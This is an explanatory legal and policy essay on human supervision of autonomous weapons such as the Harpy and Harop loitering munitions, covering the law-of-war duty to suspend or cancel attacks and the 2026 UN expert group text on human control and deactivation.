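# Human supervision of autonomous weapons from the start of an attack to its suspension or cancellation

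## What autonomous weapons are and how an attack unfolds

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Landmines fit this definition, as do ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and small aircraft that search for radars and crash into them. Most governments and campaign groups in the debate want people to keep control over these weapons. However, "human control" can mean a commander's decision to launch the weapon hours before it strikes, an operator's veto seconds before a strike, or a switch that turns the weapon off, perhaps too late to stop a strike already under way. An army could satisfy a rule that requires only "human control" with any one of these, but they would give people near the target very different levels of protection.

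### Definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person first activates the weapon, and information from its sensors then triggers the use of force. Activation, which may coincide with launch or come later, puts the weapon into a state in which it can detect and engage targets by itself. Its sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as a target, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. When the readings match, the weapon carries out an engagement, which is one application of force to one target.

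A target profile is always more general than the target a commander has in mind. A simple landmine's profile is pressure on a plate, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The ICRC (2026) therefore holds that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, proposed defining autonomous weapons by their use of target profiles. Their hardware varies widely, but they all match sensor readings to a profile, which does not require artificial intelligence.

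The United States defines the category in much the same way in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision deleted the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the test stayed the same. A supervised weapon can therefore still be an autonomous weapon. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Many are fixed in place, and armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Mines are the major exception to this pattern. The ICRC also sees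 armed forces moving away from these practices, towards mobile weapons, more kinds of target and swarms.

The definition excludes remotely piloted weapons, such as the Reaper drone, because a crew on the ground chooses the target and fires through a data link. It also excludes decision support systems, software that recommends targets but applies no force, because a person has to act on the recommendation. The ICRC also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

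The distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons is harder to maintain when operator and weapon can no longer exchange data, a state called lost link. Jamming, distance or failure can cause it. A weapon in that state might abandon the attack, continue towards the target its operator picked, or look for a target of its own. In the last case, a remotely piloted weapon has become autonomous. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive addressed this for semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected. It required designers to ensure that such a weapon on an unmanned platform would not select new targets by itself if communications degraded or failed.

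Recent wars include cases of weapons that count as autonomous and of weapons that do not, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes several of them. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, pilots used their screens to select the final target groups on Russian airfields, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition first deployed in February 2025, can reportedly complete the whole sequence from detection to strike without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. In Libya, fighters used the Turkish Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes.

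### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It destroys itself in the strike, unlike a drone such as the Reaper, which fires its missiles and flies home. It also differs from a homing missile, which has very little time or space to search. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired.

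Two models from the Israeli manufacturer IAI, the Harpy and the Harop, make the stages of an attack easy to compare. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and 1990s and hunts air-defence radars. IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s. The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, carries a camera and a two-way data link. Most of what outsiders know about either model comes from brochures and trade journalism, and Bode and Watts could not verify when armed forces run them in autonomous or manual mode. The comparison below is between a Harpy working alone and a Harop with an operator, as the available descriptions present them.

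The attack begins with planning, when staff decide what to destroy and where the munition should search for it. For a Harpy, they specify the radar frequencies that make up the target profile and program a route or coordinates that lead to the loitering area. These choices determine much of what happens later, and at this stage they can still easily be changed. A commander then authorises the attack, refuses it, or asks for a smaller area. In authorising a Harpy strike, the commander approves the destruction of any enemy radar within a certain area and period, and the weapon selects the particular radar.

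Next the crew launches the weapon. Launching the Harpy also activates it, and the attack then needs no further human action. The Harop flies itself to a holding area and circles there, but it does not attack until its operator picks a target. A Harop in this mode is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force.

During the search, the Harpy scans for radar signals on the chosen frequencies. IAI gives its endurance as nine hours, so the last human decision may come up to nine hours before the strike. The radar and the people around it may have moved in the meantime. The Harop's operator, by contrast, watches a video feed and can steer the munition to another area. The operator can also suspend the attack, which means halting it with the option of resuming later, or cancel it permanently. Letting the attack continue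 is also a choice, even though it may look like inaction.

The two weapons differ most in how they select targets. If a signal matches its profile, the Harpy homes in on the source without anyone checking what else is there. The Harop's operator looks at the image, judges whether force is appropriate and designates the target, which the munition then tracks.

According to IAI, a Harop operator can abort the dive and attack again with the same munition. Aborting the dive is a suspension, which becomes a cancellation if the operator decides not to resume the attack. A Harpy may also break off its dive and go back to circling if the radar stops transmitting, so when it works alone, the enemy radar crew is best placed to interrupt the dive. Deactivation, which means switching off the weapon or its ability to engage, is different from both. A deactivation command that reaches a munition after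 the point of no return may disable its future searches without stopping the current strike, and a single-use weapon has no future searches to disable.

After launch, the Harop's operator can intervene only through the data link. If an enemy jams the link after the operator has designated a target, the operator can no longer abort the attack, and what the weapon does next depends on how its designers programmed it for that case. Such jamming does not affect a Harpy operating on its own, which helps explain why armed forces facing heavy electronic warfare want such weapons.

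The last step is assessment, which requires another source, such as a second aircraft, because the munition has destroyed itself and can't show what it hit. For a single munition, assessment comes too late to change anything. But under the law of war one attack may include many engagements, and when several munitions are in the air, the result of the first can be a reason to call back the rest.

### In, on and out of the loop

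Officials and journalists usually describe the human role with three labels. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes the definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction. The Harop with its operator fits the first label, an automatic ship's gun with a sailor supervising it fits the second, and the Harpy working alone fits the third.

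DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop these labels, and his first objection is that the right label depends on how one defines the loop. He uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A driver who sets it, steers and can switch it off is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for managing its speed. Definitions of the loop also differ for weapons. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, so on his view nobody is in the loop of a Harpy strike. James Baker argued in a book on AI and national security that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

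The same weapon can also have different labels. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", because they can run a whole mission by themselves while a person supervises. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator "in the loop". If so, the difference lies in design settings and operating procedure, and an army under pressure can change a procedure much faster than it can buy a new weapon.

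A more serious problem for control is that the labels set no standard for what the person contributes. Someone who presses a button every time a red light comes on is in the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but typically has little time before the gun fires. A former operator said that this kind of involvement starts to reach the limits of how fast people can react. Some writers would count such an operator as out of the loop, whatever the manual calls the role.

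Operators described as "on the loop" can have very different degrees of control, depending on their information, time and remaining options. The Harop operator sees an image of the target and perhaps of the people beside it, while a C-RAM operator has to certify a fast-moving object almost at once. The time available ranges from hours, while a munition circles, to an interval too short for thought. Even an operator with a clear picture and plenty of time cannot stop the attack if the communication link has failed or the munition is past the point where it can turn away.

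DiNapoli adds that the labels direct attention to the person at the controls and away from earlier human choices. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A weapon's designers likewise decide what its operator can see and whether an abort command exists.

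The labels have some use for rough sorting, and DiNapoli allows that they can describe a single, isolated decision, but they are a poor guide to the rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", the term Article 36 introduced in 2013 for the degree of human control that rules should require over the use of force. Meeting that standard takes more than a person's presence, but whoever adopts it still has to decide what counts as meaningful at each stage of an attack.

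### The Convention and its expert group

States have discussed these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and which now has 128 states parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings took place from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Every party may take part, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may attend. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. In 2021, for instance, the group could not agree on how to record its conclusions. The consensus rule gives drafters a reason to choose wording that opposing governments can interpret differently,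 particularly on contested matters such as the human role. The group still reached a consensus text in September 2026, and in November the parties gave it two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether that instrument will be legally binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

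## What the law of war requires at each point of an attack

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaffirmed in 2019. The most detailed rules on conducting an attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that covers international conflicts. Two principles underlie the article. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Delegates negotiated Article 57 in the 1970s with commanders, pilots and gunners in mind, and lawyers now disagree about how to apply it when no person picked the particular target.

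### Article 57, duty by duty

The article opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in "military operations". Quéguiner (2006) points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this term is wider than "attack" because it includes troop movements and other deployments before combat. An army must therefore take this care while a munition is only circling, whether or not an attack has legally begun.

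Three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive.

Verification does not have to produce certainty, but Quéguiner holds that bombing on mere suspicion breaks the rule, and that attackers must update their information if time passes between the plan and the attack. Users of autonomous weapons will struggle to meet these requirements because the weapons select all their targets after the planning is over. The planners of a Harpy strike can check that the frequencies in the target profile belong to military radars, but they cannot check the particular radar or who is standing beside it. Reports from the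 2003 war in Iraq, which Quéguiner cites, suggest that American procedures for estimating civilian harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance, but that when targets appeared suddenly, staff had no time for a precise assessment and disproportionate bombing often resulted.

The choice of tactics includes details such as the timing and direction of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall into the river rather than on houses. For an autonomous weapon, the comparable choices are the search area, the duration, the number of munitions and the target profile.

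Under Article 57, attackers must also suspend an attack, or cancel it altogether, once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty binds those who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after aircraft had struck a convoy several times, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled the attack when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In a case that NATO described four days later, a pilot launched an attack on a radar, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. The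 duty can therefore continue after launch if someone can still redirect the weapon.

The remaining duties are to warn of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A person who activates an autonomous weapon can make that choice only in advance, for instance by setting a search area that excludes a radar beside an apartment block.

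### What "feasible" means, and whom the rules bind

Most of these duties require only what is feasible. The ICRC uses a definition from treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, under which a precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an entry in its online casebook, lists factors that may count, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the need to save some weapons for later. A commander can sometimes justify an option that is riskier for civilians on these grounds, but needs a reason why the safer one was not feasible.

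The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* argues that the meaning of "feasible" has evolved with new methods of gathering and combining information. By the same reasoning, as video links become cheaper and harder to jam, an army will find it harder to justify leaving them out.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 comes from, is not a party. Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, can still bind both. Rule 19 of the Red Cross study, listed in Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, obliges each side to do "everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" once it is clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike Article 57, the rule also applies in civil wars, such as the one in Libya.

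Rule 19 limits the duty to cancel an attack to what is "feasible", but the treaty does not. Parties to the Protocol therefore have a stricter duty on paper than the United States or Türkiye. The difference is probably small in practice, because nobody can cancel an attack they have no power to stop. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that the duty binds only those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel.

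The study is the Red Cross's account of custom, and states may dispute it, but there is good evidence that the United States accepts the substance of Rule 19. A US Air Force pamphlet used the wording of the duty to cancel in 1976, a year before states adopted the Protocol. Jensen (2020), an American law professor, rejects any legal requirement for human judgement in targeting, but his *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* still treats the precautions in attack as customary law that binds all states.

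The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that the US Department of Defense revised the manual in July 2023, adding a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department said that the manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. It added that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of what they know at the time. This allows quick decisions based on limited information but still requires a person to make them.

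### One activation, twelve strikes

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. This definition does not settle whether a weapon that strikes repeatedly carries out one attack or many, or when an attack begins. Suppose that at 06:00 a commander activates twelve loitering munitions, which search 400 square kilometres for air-defence radars. They strike twelve radars, one at a time, the last at noon.

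If the attack is the activation of the weapon, all the duties apply at 06:00. The commander verifies the targets, weighs the expected harm and decides once, and there is nothing left to cancel after that. The law on mines offers some support for this view, since several rules that usually apply to attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine. But this view removes the duty to cancel when that duty would be most useful. If refugees set up camp beside a radar at 10:00, only the general duty of constant care would still protect them.

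If each engagement is a separate attack, there are twelve attacks, and each begins when a signal matches the profile. Each requires verification, a proportionality assessment and readiness to cancel. A person who had to do all this would need information about each radar and time to refuse each strike, as a Harop operator has. But if the law lets software do it, the person has nothing to do after 06:00. This reading could therefore place either the heaviest or the lightest burden on the person.

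On a third reading, the whole operation is one attack that lasts from 06:00 to noon. The commander makes one overall assessment and has to be ready to cancel throughout. If the third strike kills a family living next to a radar, it may become apparent that the other nine would do similar harm, and the commander would then have to halt them. However, treating the strikes together can make civilian deaths easier to justify. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that the military advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that destroys every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance. Destroying one bridge achieves little, so a pilot might think that strike disproportionate even though the operation is lawful. Similarly, a strike that would be unlawful if it gained only one radar might be lawful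 as part of disabling an entire air-defence network.

The ICRC combines elements of these readings. It treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. The example would therefore involve twelve attacks, all starting at 06:00 and ending at different times. At 06:00 the commander has to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes across the area and the six hours. The twelfth attack is in progress all morning, so the duty to cancel it lasts until noon. The ICRC lets the commander weigh the advantage of the wider attack only if the strikes belong together and the operation has defined limits. Strikes on twelve radars in one air-defence network would qualify.

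The ICRC presents this as its own view and acknowledges that others differ. Oddly, the view implies that the attack on a radar that drives into the area at 11:00 would have begun five hours before the radar arrived. But it fits the purpose of Article 57 better than the alternatives, because it puts the main assessment at the last moment when a person is certain to be involved and keeps the duty to cancel in force afterwards.

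The number of strikes matters whichever reading is adopted. If each strike has a 5 per cent chance of hitting civilians, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve will hit civilians is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. A commander who considers the strikes one at a time might accept each of them, even though their combined risk would look unacceptable. The ICRC wants to restrict the number of strikes in a single operation, among other limits.

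### Surrender and wounding

An assessment made at 06:00 is useful only while the targets keep their legal status. A military radar will probably remain a lawful target all morning, but a civilian lorry requisitioned by an army is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying troops. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.

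The status of people can change much faster. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender and those too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A strike that was lawful when the weapon selected a soldier as its target can therefore become unlawful in the few seconds before impact.

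Recognising the change is difficult even for people. The ICRC points out that there is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care. To prevent an unlawful strike, a human supervisor would have to see the person, understand the gesture and stop the weapon, all within seconds.

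Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A gunner many kilometres away often cannot recognise them, and the law does not ban artillery on the ground that it kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The gunner does, however, fire at a position that someone has identified as the enemy's. With an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, the presence of a person triggers the strike, and a wounded soldier may match the target profile as well as a fighting one. The ICRC argues that an army using such weapons in large numbers could be expected to strike many people who were already out of the fight. Depending on the circumstances, this could breach the ban on denial of quarter, which means conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

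The ICRC (2026) repeated this warning in August and added that police use of such weapons would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Whether someone has to be able to notice

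The duty to cancel applies once the problem "becomes apparent", but Article 57 does not specify to whom. If nobody is watching the weapon, the problem may not become apparent to anyone.

On a narrow reading, the duty applies only to attackers who realise that their attack is unlawful. The negotiating record gives this reading some support, because Brazil's delegation said it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. The duty would then not apply to the user of an unsupervised weapon unless they learned of the problem some other way, and any fault would lie in the planning.

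The ICRC takes the wider view that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. On this view, an army cannot escape the duty by arranging not to know. Quéguiner describes a tank driver with orders to fire at a bridge, who sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver must at least suspend the attack, and may not carry on in "wilful blindness" by assuming that the planners allowed for the civilians. The example shows that people who see a problem have to act on it, but because the driver already had the information, it does not show that an army has to put someone in a position to see.

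A comparison with Article 41 supports the narrow reading of the duty to cancel, because the drafters covered what an attacker "should" recognise in that article but not in Article 57. However, an army that switched off its video feeds to avoid learning about civilians would hardly be taking constant care, and would have trouble showing that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets. The better conclusion is that the duty to cancel depends on actual awareness, while the other duties in Article 57 limit an attacker's freedom to remain unaware.

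### An analysis or a human judgement

A more basic dispute is whether the law requires a human to make these assessments. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not that a person perform it. In his view, the phrase "those who plan or decide" concerns rank. At the negotiations, Switzerland and other states worried that the wording would burden junior officers, and the drafters wanted one provision to cover every level of command.

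Jensen also uses an example by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target and does no legal analysis, relying on the staff who approved the target and on the aircraft's computer. Control in modern armies is already spread over many people and machines. Jensen concludes that the law should demand the "best application possible", even if a machine achieves it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself.

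In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not state the organisation's own position, the legal scholar Tim McFarland argued that an autonomous weapon carries out a decision process that humans defined earlier, when they wrote its software. On his account, an attacker may therefore sometimes meet the duties of precaution, including the duty to cancel an attack, by relying on the weapon. He accepted that in other cases these duties may require a great deal of direct human involvement.

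The ICRC replies that states and armed groups are abstract entities and can apply the law only through human beings. Software can do technical tasks, such as comparing a signal with a profile, but a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the software is good enough for that particular attack. That person remains accountable for both judgements. The ICRC also says that a technical feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not by itself fulfil the duty of precaution. Instructions given before an attack are also insufficient on their own, because the law imposes a continuing duty to cancel.

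This last point is a serious problem for McFarland's argument. If software embodies a decision that people made earlier, it resembles an instruction given in advance. He could answer that software can also include conditions for breaking off the attack and keep checking them until impact. That works for changes its designers foresaw. In the Yugoslav convoy case, however, the doubt came from general knowledge of how the enemy usually travelled. A weapon that checked only whether each vehicle matched a military profile would have had no basis for stopping. But people had struck the convoy several times before anyone had doubts, so the case also shows how late human judgement can come.

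Jensen's argument has a different weakness. Article 57 requires a judgement about whether civilian harm would be "excessive", and there is no agreed scale for measuring this. Jensen himself quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn such principles, because it would need precise labels that the law deliberately does not supply. Jensen also accepted in 2020 that technology was not capable of human-like judgement, and that states may not use a weapon that cannot apply the required precautions. His argument would therefore permit only a future machine that could do the whole analysis.

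The ICRC's position is stronger on accountability than on supervision. It maintains that people can make the legal assessment only before activation, because after that the weapon selects and engages targets without them. If so, the human judgement that the law requires could be complete before the first strike. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, but did not specify when someone must exercise it. The ICRC derives the need for supervision mainly from the duty to cancel. It also wants a new treaty to spell out the requirement, and acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law demands. Existing law therefore firmly supports requiring a person to assess the activation and answer for it, but the case for requiring someone to watch the attack depends much more on what is feasible.

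### Weapons that cannot be recalled

Ordinary weapons suggest that an army does not breach the duty to cancel by sending a weapon it cannot call back. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre as saying that the inability to abort an attack after launch has been the essence of projectile weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and some Tomahawk cruise missiles may take about 100 minutes to reach their target. On this view, cancelling after launch is feasible only if the weapon's design allows it.

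The ICRC argues that attackers cannot use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the commander could have used a weapon that let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. Any breach then occurs when the commander selects the weapon, perhaps hours before anyone wants to stop it.

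Quéguiner similarly concludes that states have no duty to buy precision weapons, but must use the ones they have where practically possible. If the same reasoning applies to the ability to recall a weapon, an army that owns only Harpys could use them, subject to all the other rules. An army that also owns Harops would need a reason to send a Harpy into an area where civilians might appear. The reason could be jamming that would cut the Harop's link, or a need to keep the Harops for a more dangerous mission.

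Jensen is stricter than the ICRC on one point. He writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. The ICRC would allow some weapons that their users cannot supervise or stop, if the weapons can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. A Harpy operating alone receives no messages and senses only radar signals, so it would not react to a school bus parked beside a radar that was still transmitting. Taken literally, Jensen's condition would rule out such a weapon wherever civilians might turn up. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that some attacks cannot be stopped once under way.

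The comparison with artillery is also limited by timing. A shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that someone chose, so the situation has little time to change, whereas a loitering munition may select its target hours after launch, anywhere in its search area. Launching a weapon that cannot be recalled therefore does not automatically breach the duty to cancel, but it makes the earlier duties more demanding. The commander must show that no practicable alternative would have exposed civilians to less danger, and must foresee well enough what the weapon might strike. If the search area is too large or the period too long to foresee this, the launch is itself an unlawful indiscriminate attack.

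## What the United Nations text of 2026 says about human control

Existing law leaves open whether anyone has to watch an autonomous weapon after activating it. States had a chance to settle this in the text that the Group of Governmental Experts negotiated from 2024 to 2026. The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document. It met formally for 30 days over those three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" during the second session of 2024, and the group worked from successive versions of it until the negotiations ended.

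The group adopted the final version by consensus as part of its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date is 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch had suggested that delegates "stop the clock", according to one of the United Nations' automatic transcripts. These transcripts are not official records and contain errors, but they show what governments wanted from the wording. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed the text.

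The adopted text is not a treaty and creates no obligations. The measures on human control quoted below come from an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Governments changed parts of that draft before they adopted the report.

### How the drafts changed

The November 2024 version included a ban on weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. The December 2025 version had no such ban, but stated that this judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The ban would have made a weapon without such control unlawful whatever it hit. Under the later wording, control is a means of complying with the law, so a government could argue that a weapon that reliably strikes only lawful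 targets needs less control.

The version of 12 May 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this version was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Other countries were not ready to start negotiating, and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes disputes at the same session over the word "identify" in the definition and over which phrase to use for human control.

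By December the restriction on targets used the vaguer term "military objects", and the draft report of July 2026 omitted the restriction. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, provided states kept the draft's requirement for human judgement and control and the four measures attached to that requirement.

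That requirement was in paragraph 36 of the July draft, but the numbering changed between versions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June 2026, the draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and separate suggestions from the Chair. The measures were in paragraph 37 of the revised draft. On the last evening, Türkiye referred to a paragraph 36D on mission parameters, so the measures had apparently moved back to 36 by then.

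### From activation to the end of an attack

Most of the December measures concern the start of an attack. States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to what the weapon will identify, select and engage. Those responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Another measure would confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter". A commander already makes such choices when planning a Harpy strike. The draft sets no figure for any of these limits, so the perimeter could enclose one airfield or an entire front.

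The limit on the number of engagements has the most direct effect on how often a person must decide. If the limit is one, the weapon has to stop after each strike until someone activates it again, while if it is twelve, a single decision at 06:00 covers every radar in the example of the twelve munitions. By the final session, the text no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC asked for the reference to be restored, as Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done that morning, according to a transcript of the session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC denied that the reference merely duplicated the limit on the scale of an operation. It is right, because the combined risk to civilians rises with each further strike, even if the area and duration stay the same.

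The draft contains much less about the period when the attack is under way. It says a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This measure keeps the commander's instructions in force but does not require anyone to check whether they still make sense. If refugees set up camp beside a radar at 10:00, a weapon that follows its 06:00 parameters exactly would still comply. The draft also recommends measures that would help a supervisor but do not require an army to provide one: understandable interfaces, training, and steps to reduce automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

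The draft does not use the words "suspend" or "cancel". It covers suspension and cancellation only indirectly, by requiring states to use autonomous weapons in accordance with the law on precautions in attack. It therefore does not settle the disagreement over whether the duty to cancel an attack obliges anyone to keep watching it.

### The deactivation clause

Under one measure in the text, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

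The clause does not define "timely". Suppose that one of the twelve munitions strikes every half-hour from 06:30 to noon, and that a deactivation order takes 40 minutes to reach them. A commander who hears about the refugees just after 10:00 and gives the order at once can prevent the last three strikes, but not the one at 10:30. If the camp is beside the radar hit at 10:30, the order arrives too late to protect the people in it, although the army could fairly say that it ended the attack early. A 40-minute delay would make the clause meaningless for a ship's gun but might be acceptable for a sea mine that stays in place for months. To distinguish these cases, the clause would have to name the event that deactivation must precede, such as the next engagement.

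The words "and/or" allow a state to comply with a timer alone. A munition that destroys itself at noon satisfies the clause even if nobody can contact it at 10:00. The timer limits how long the danger lasts, but someone sets it before the attack begins, and it cannot adjust to later events.

One practical reason to permit timers is that they still run when jamming prevents a weapon from receiving orders. But the clause does not ask for the backup that the ICRC wants in weapons that nobody can stop. The risk of jamming is a reason to fit a timer in addition to a way for a human to stop the weapon, but it does not justify letting an army with a working data link rely on the timer instead.

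Even deactivating a munition before its point of no return may not cancel the attack. If several munitions are searching for the same radar, the others can still hit it after one is switched off. The clause also does not provide for suspending an attack. If a commander had doubts like those of NATO's planners about the Yugoslav convoy, but could stop the attack only by destroying a group of expensive munitions in the air, the commander would have a strong incentive to let it continue.

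### Direct and indirect control

In den Bosch asked governments in 2025 how much control people must have while an attack is under way. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he first asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its targets. He then asked whether "context-appropriate" control meant accepting that people could sometimes act more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, and which circumstances should determine the amount and timing of control. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that he put these questions to the group in March and again in consultations that May.

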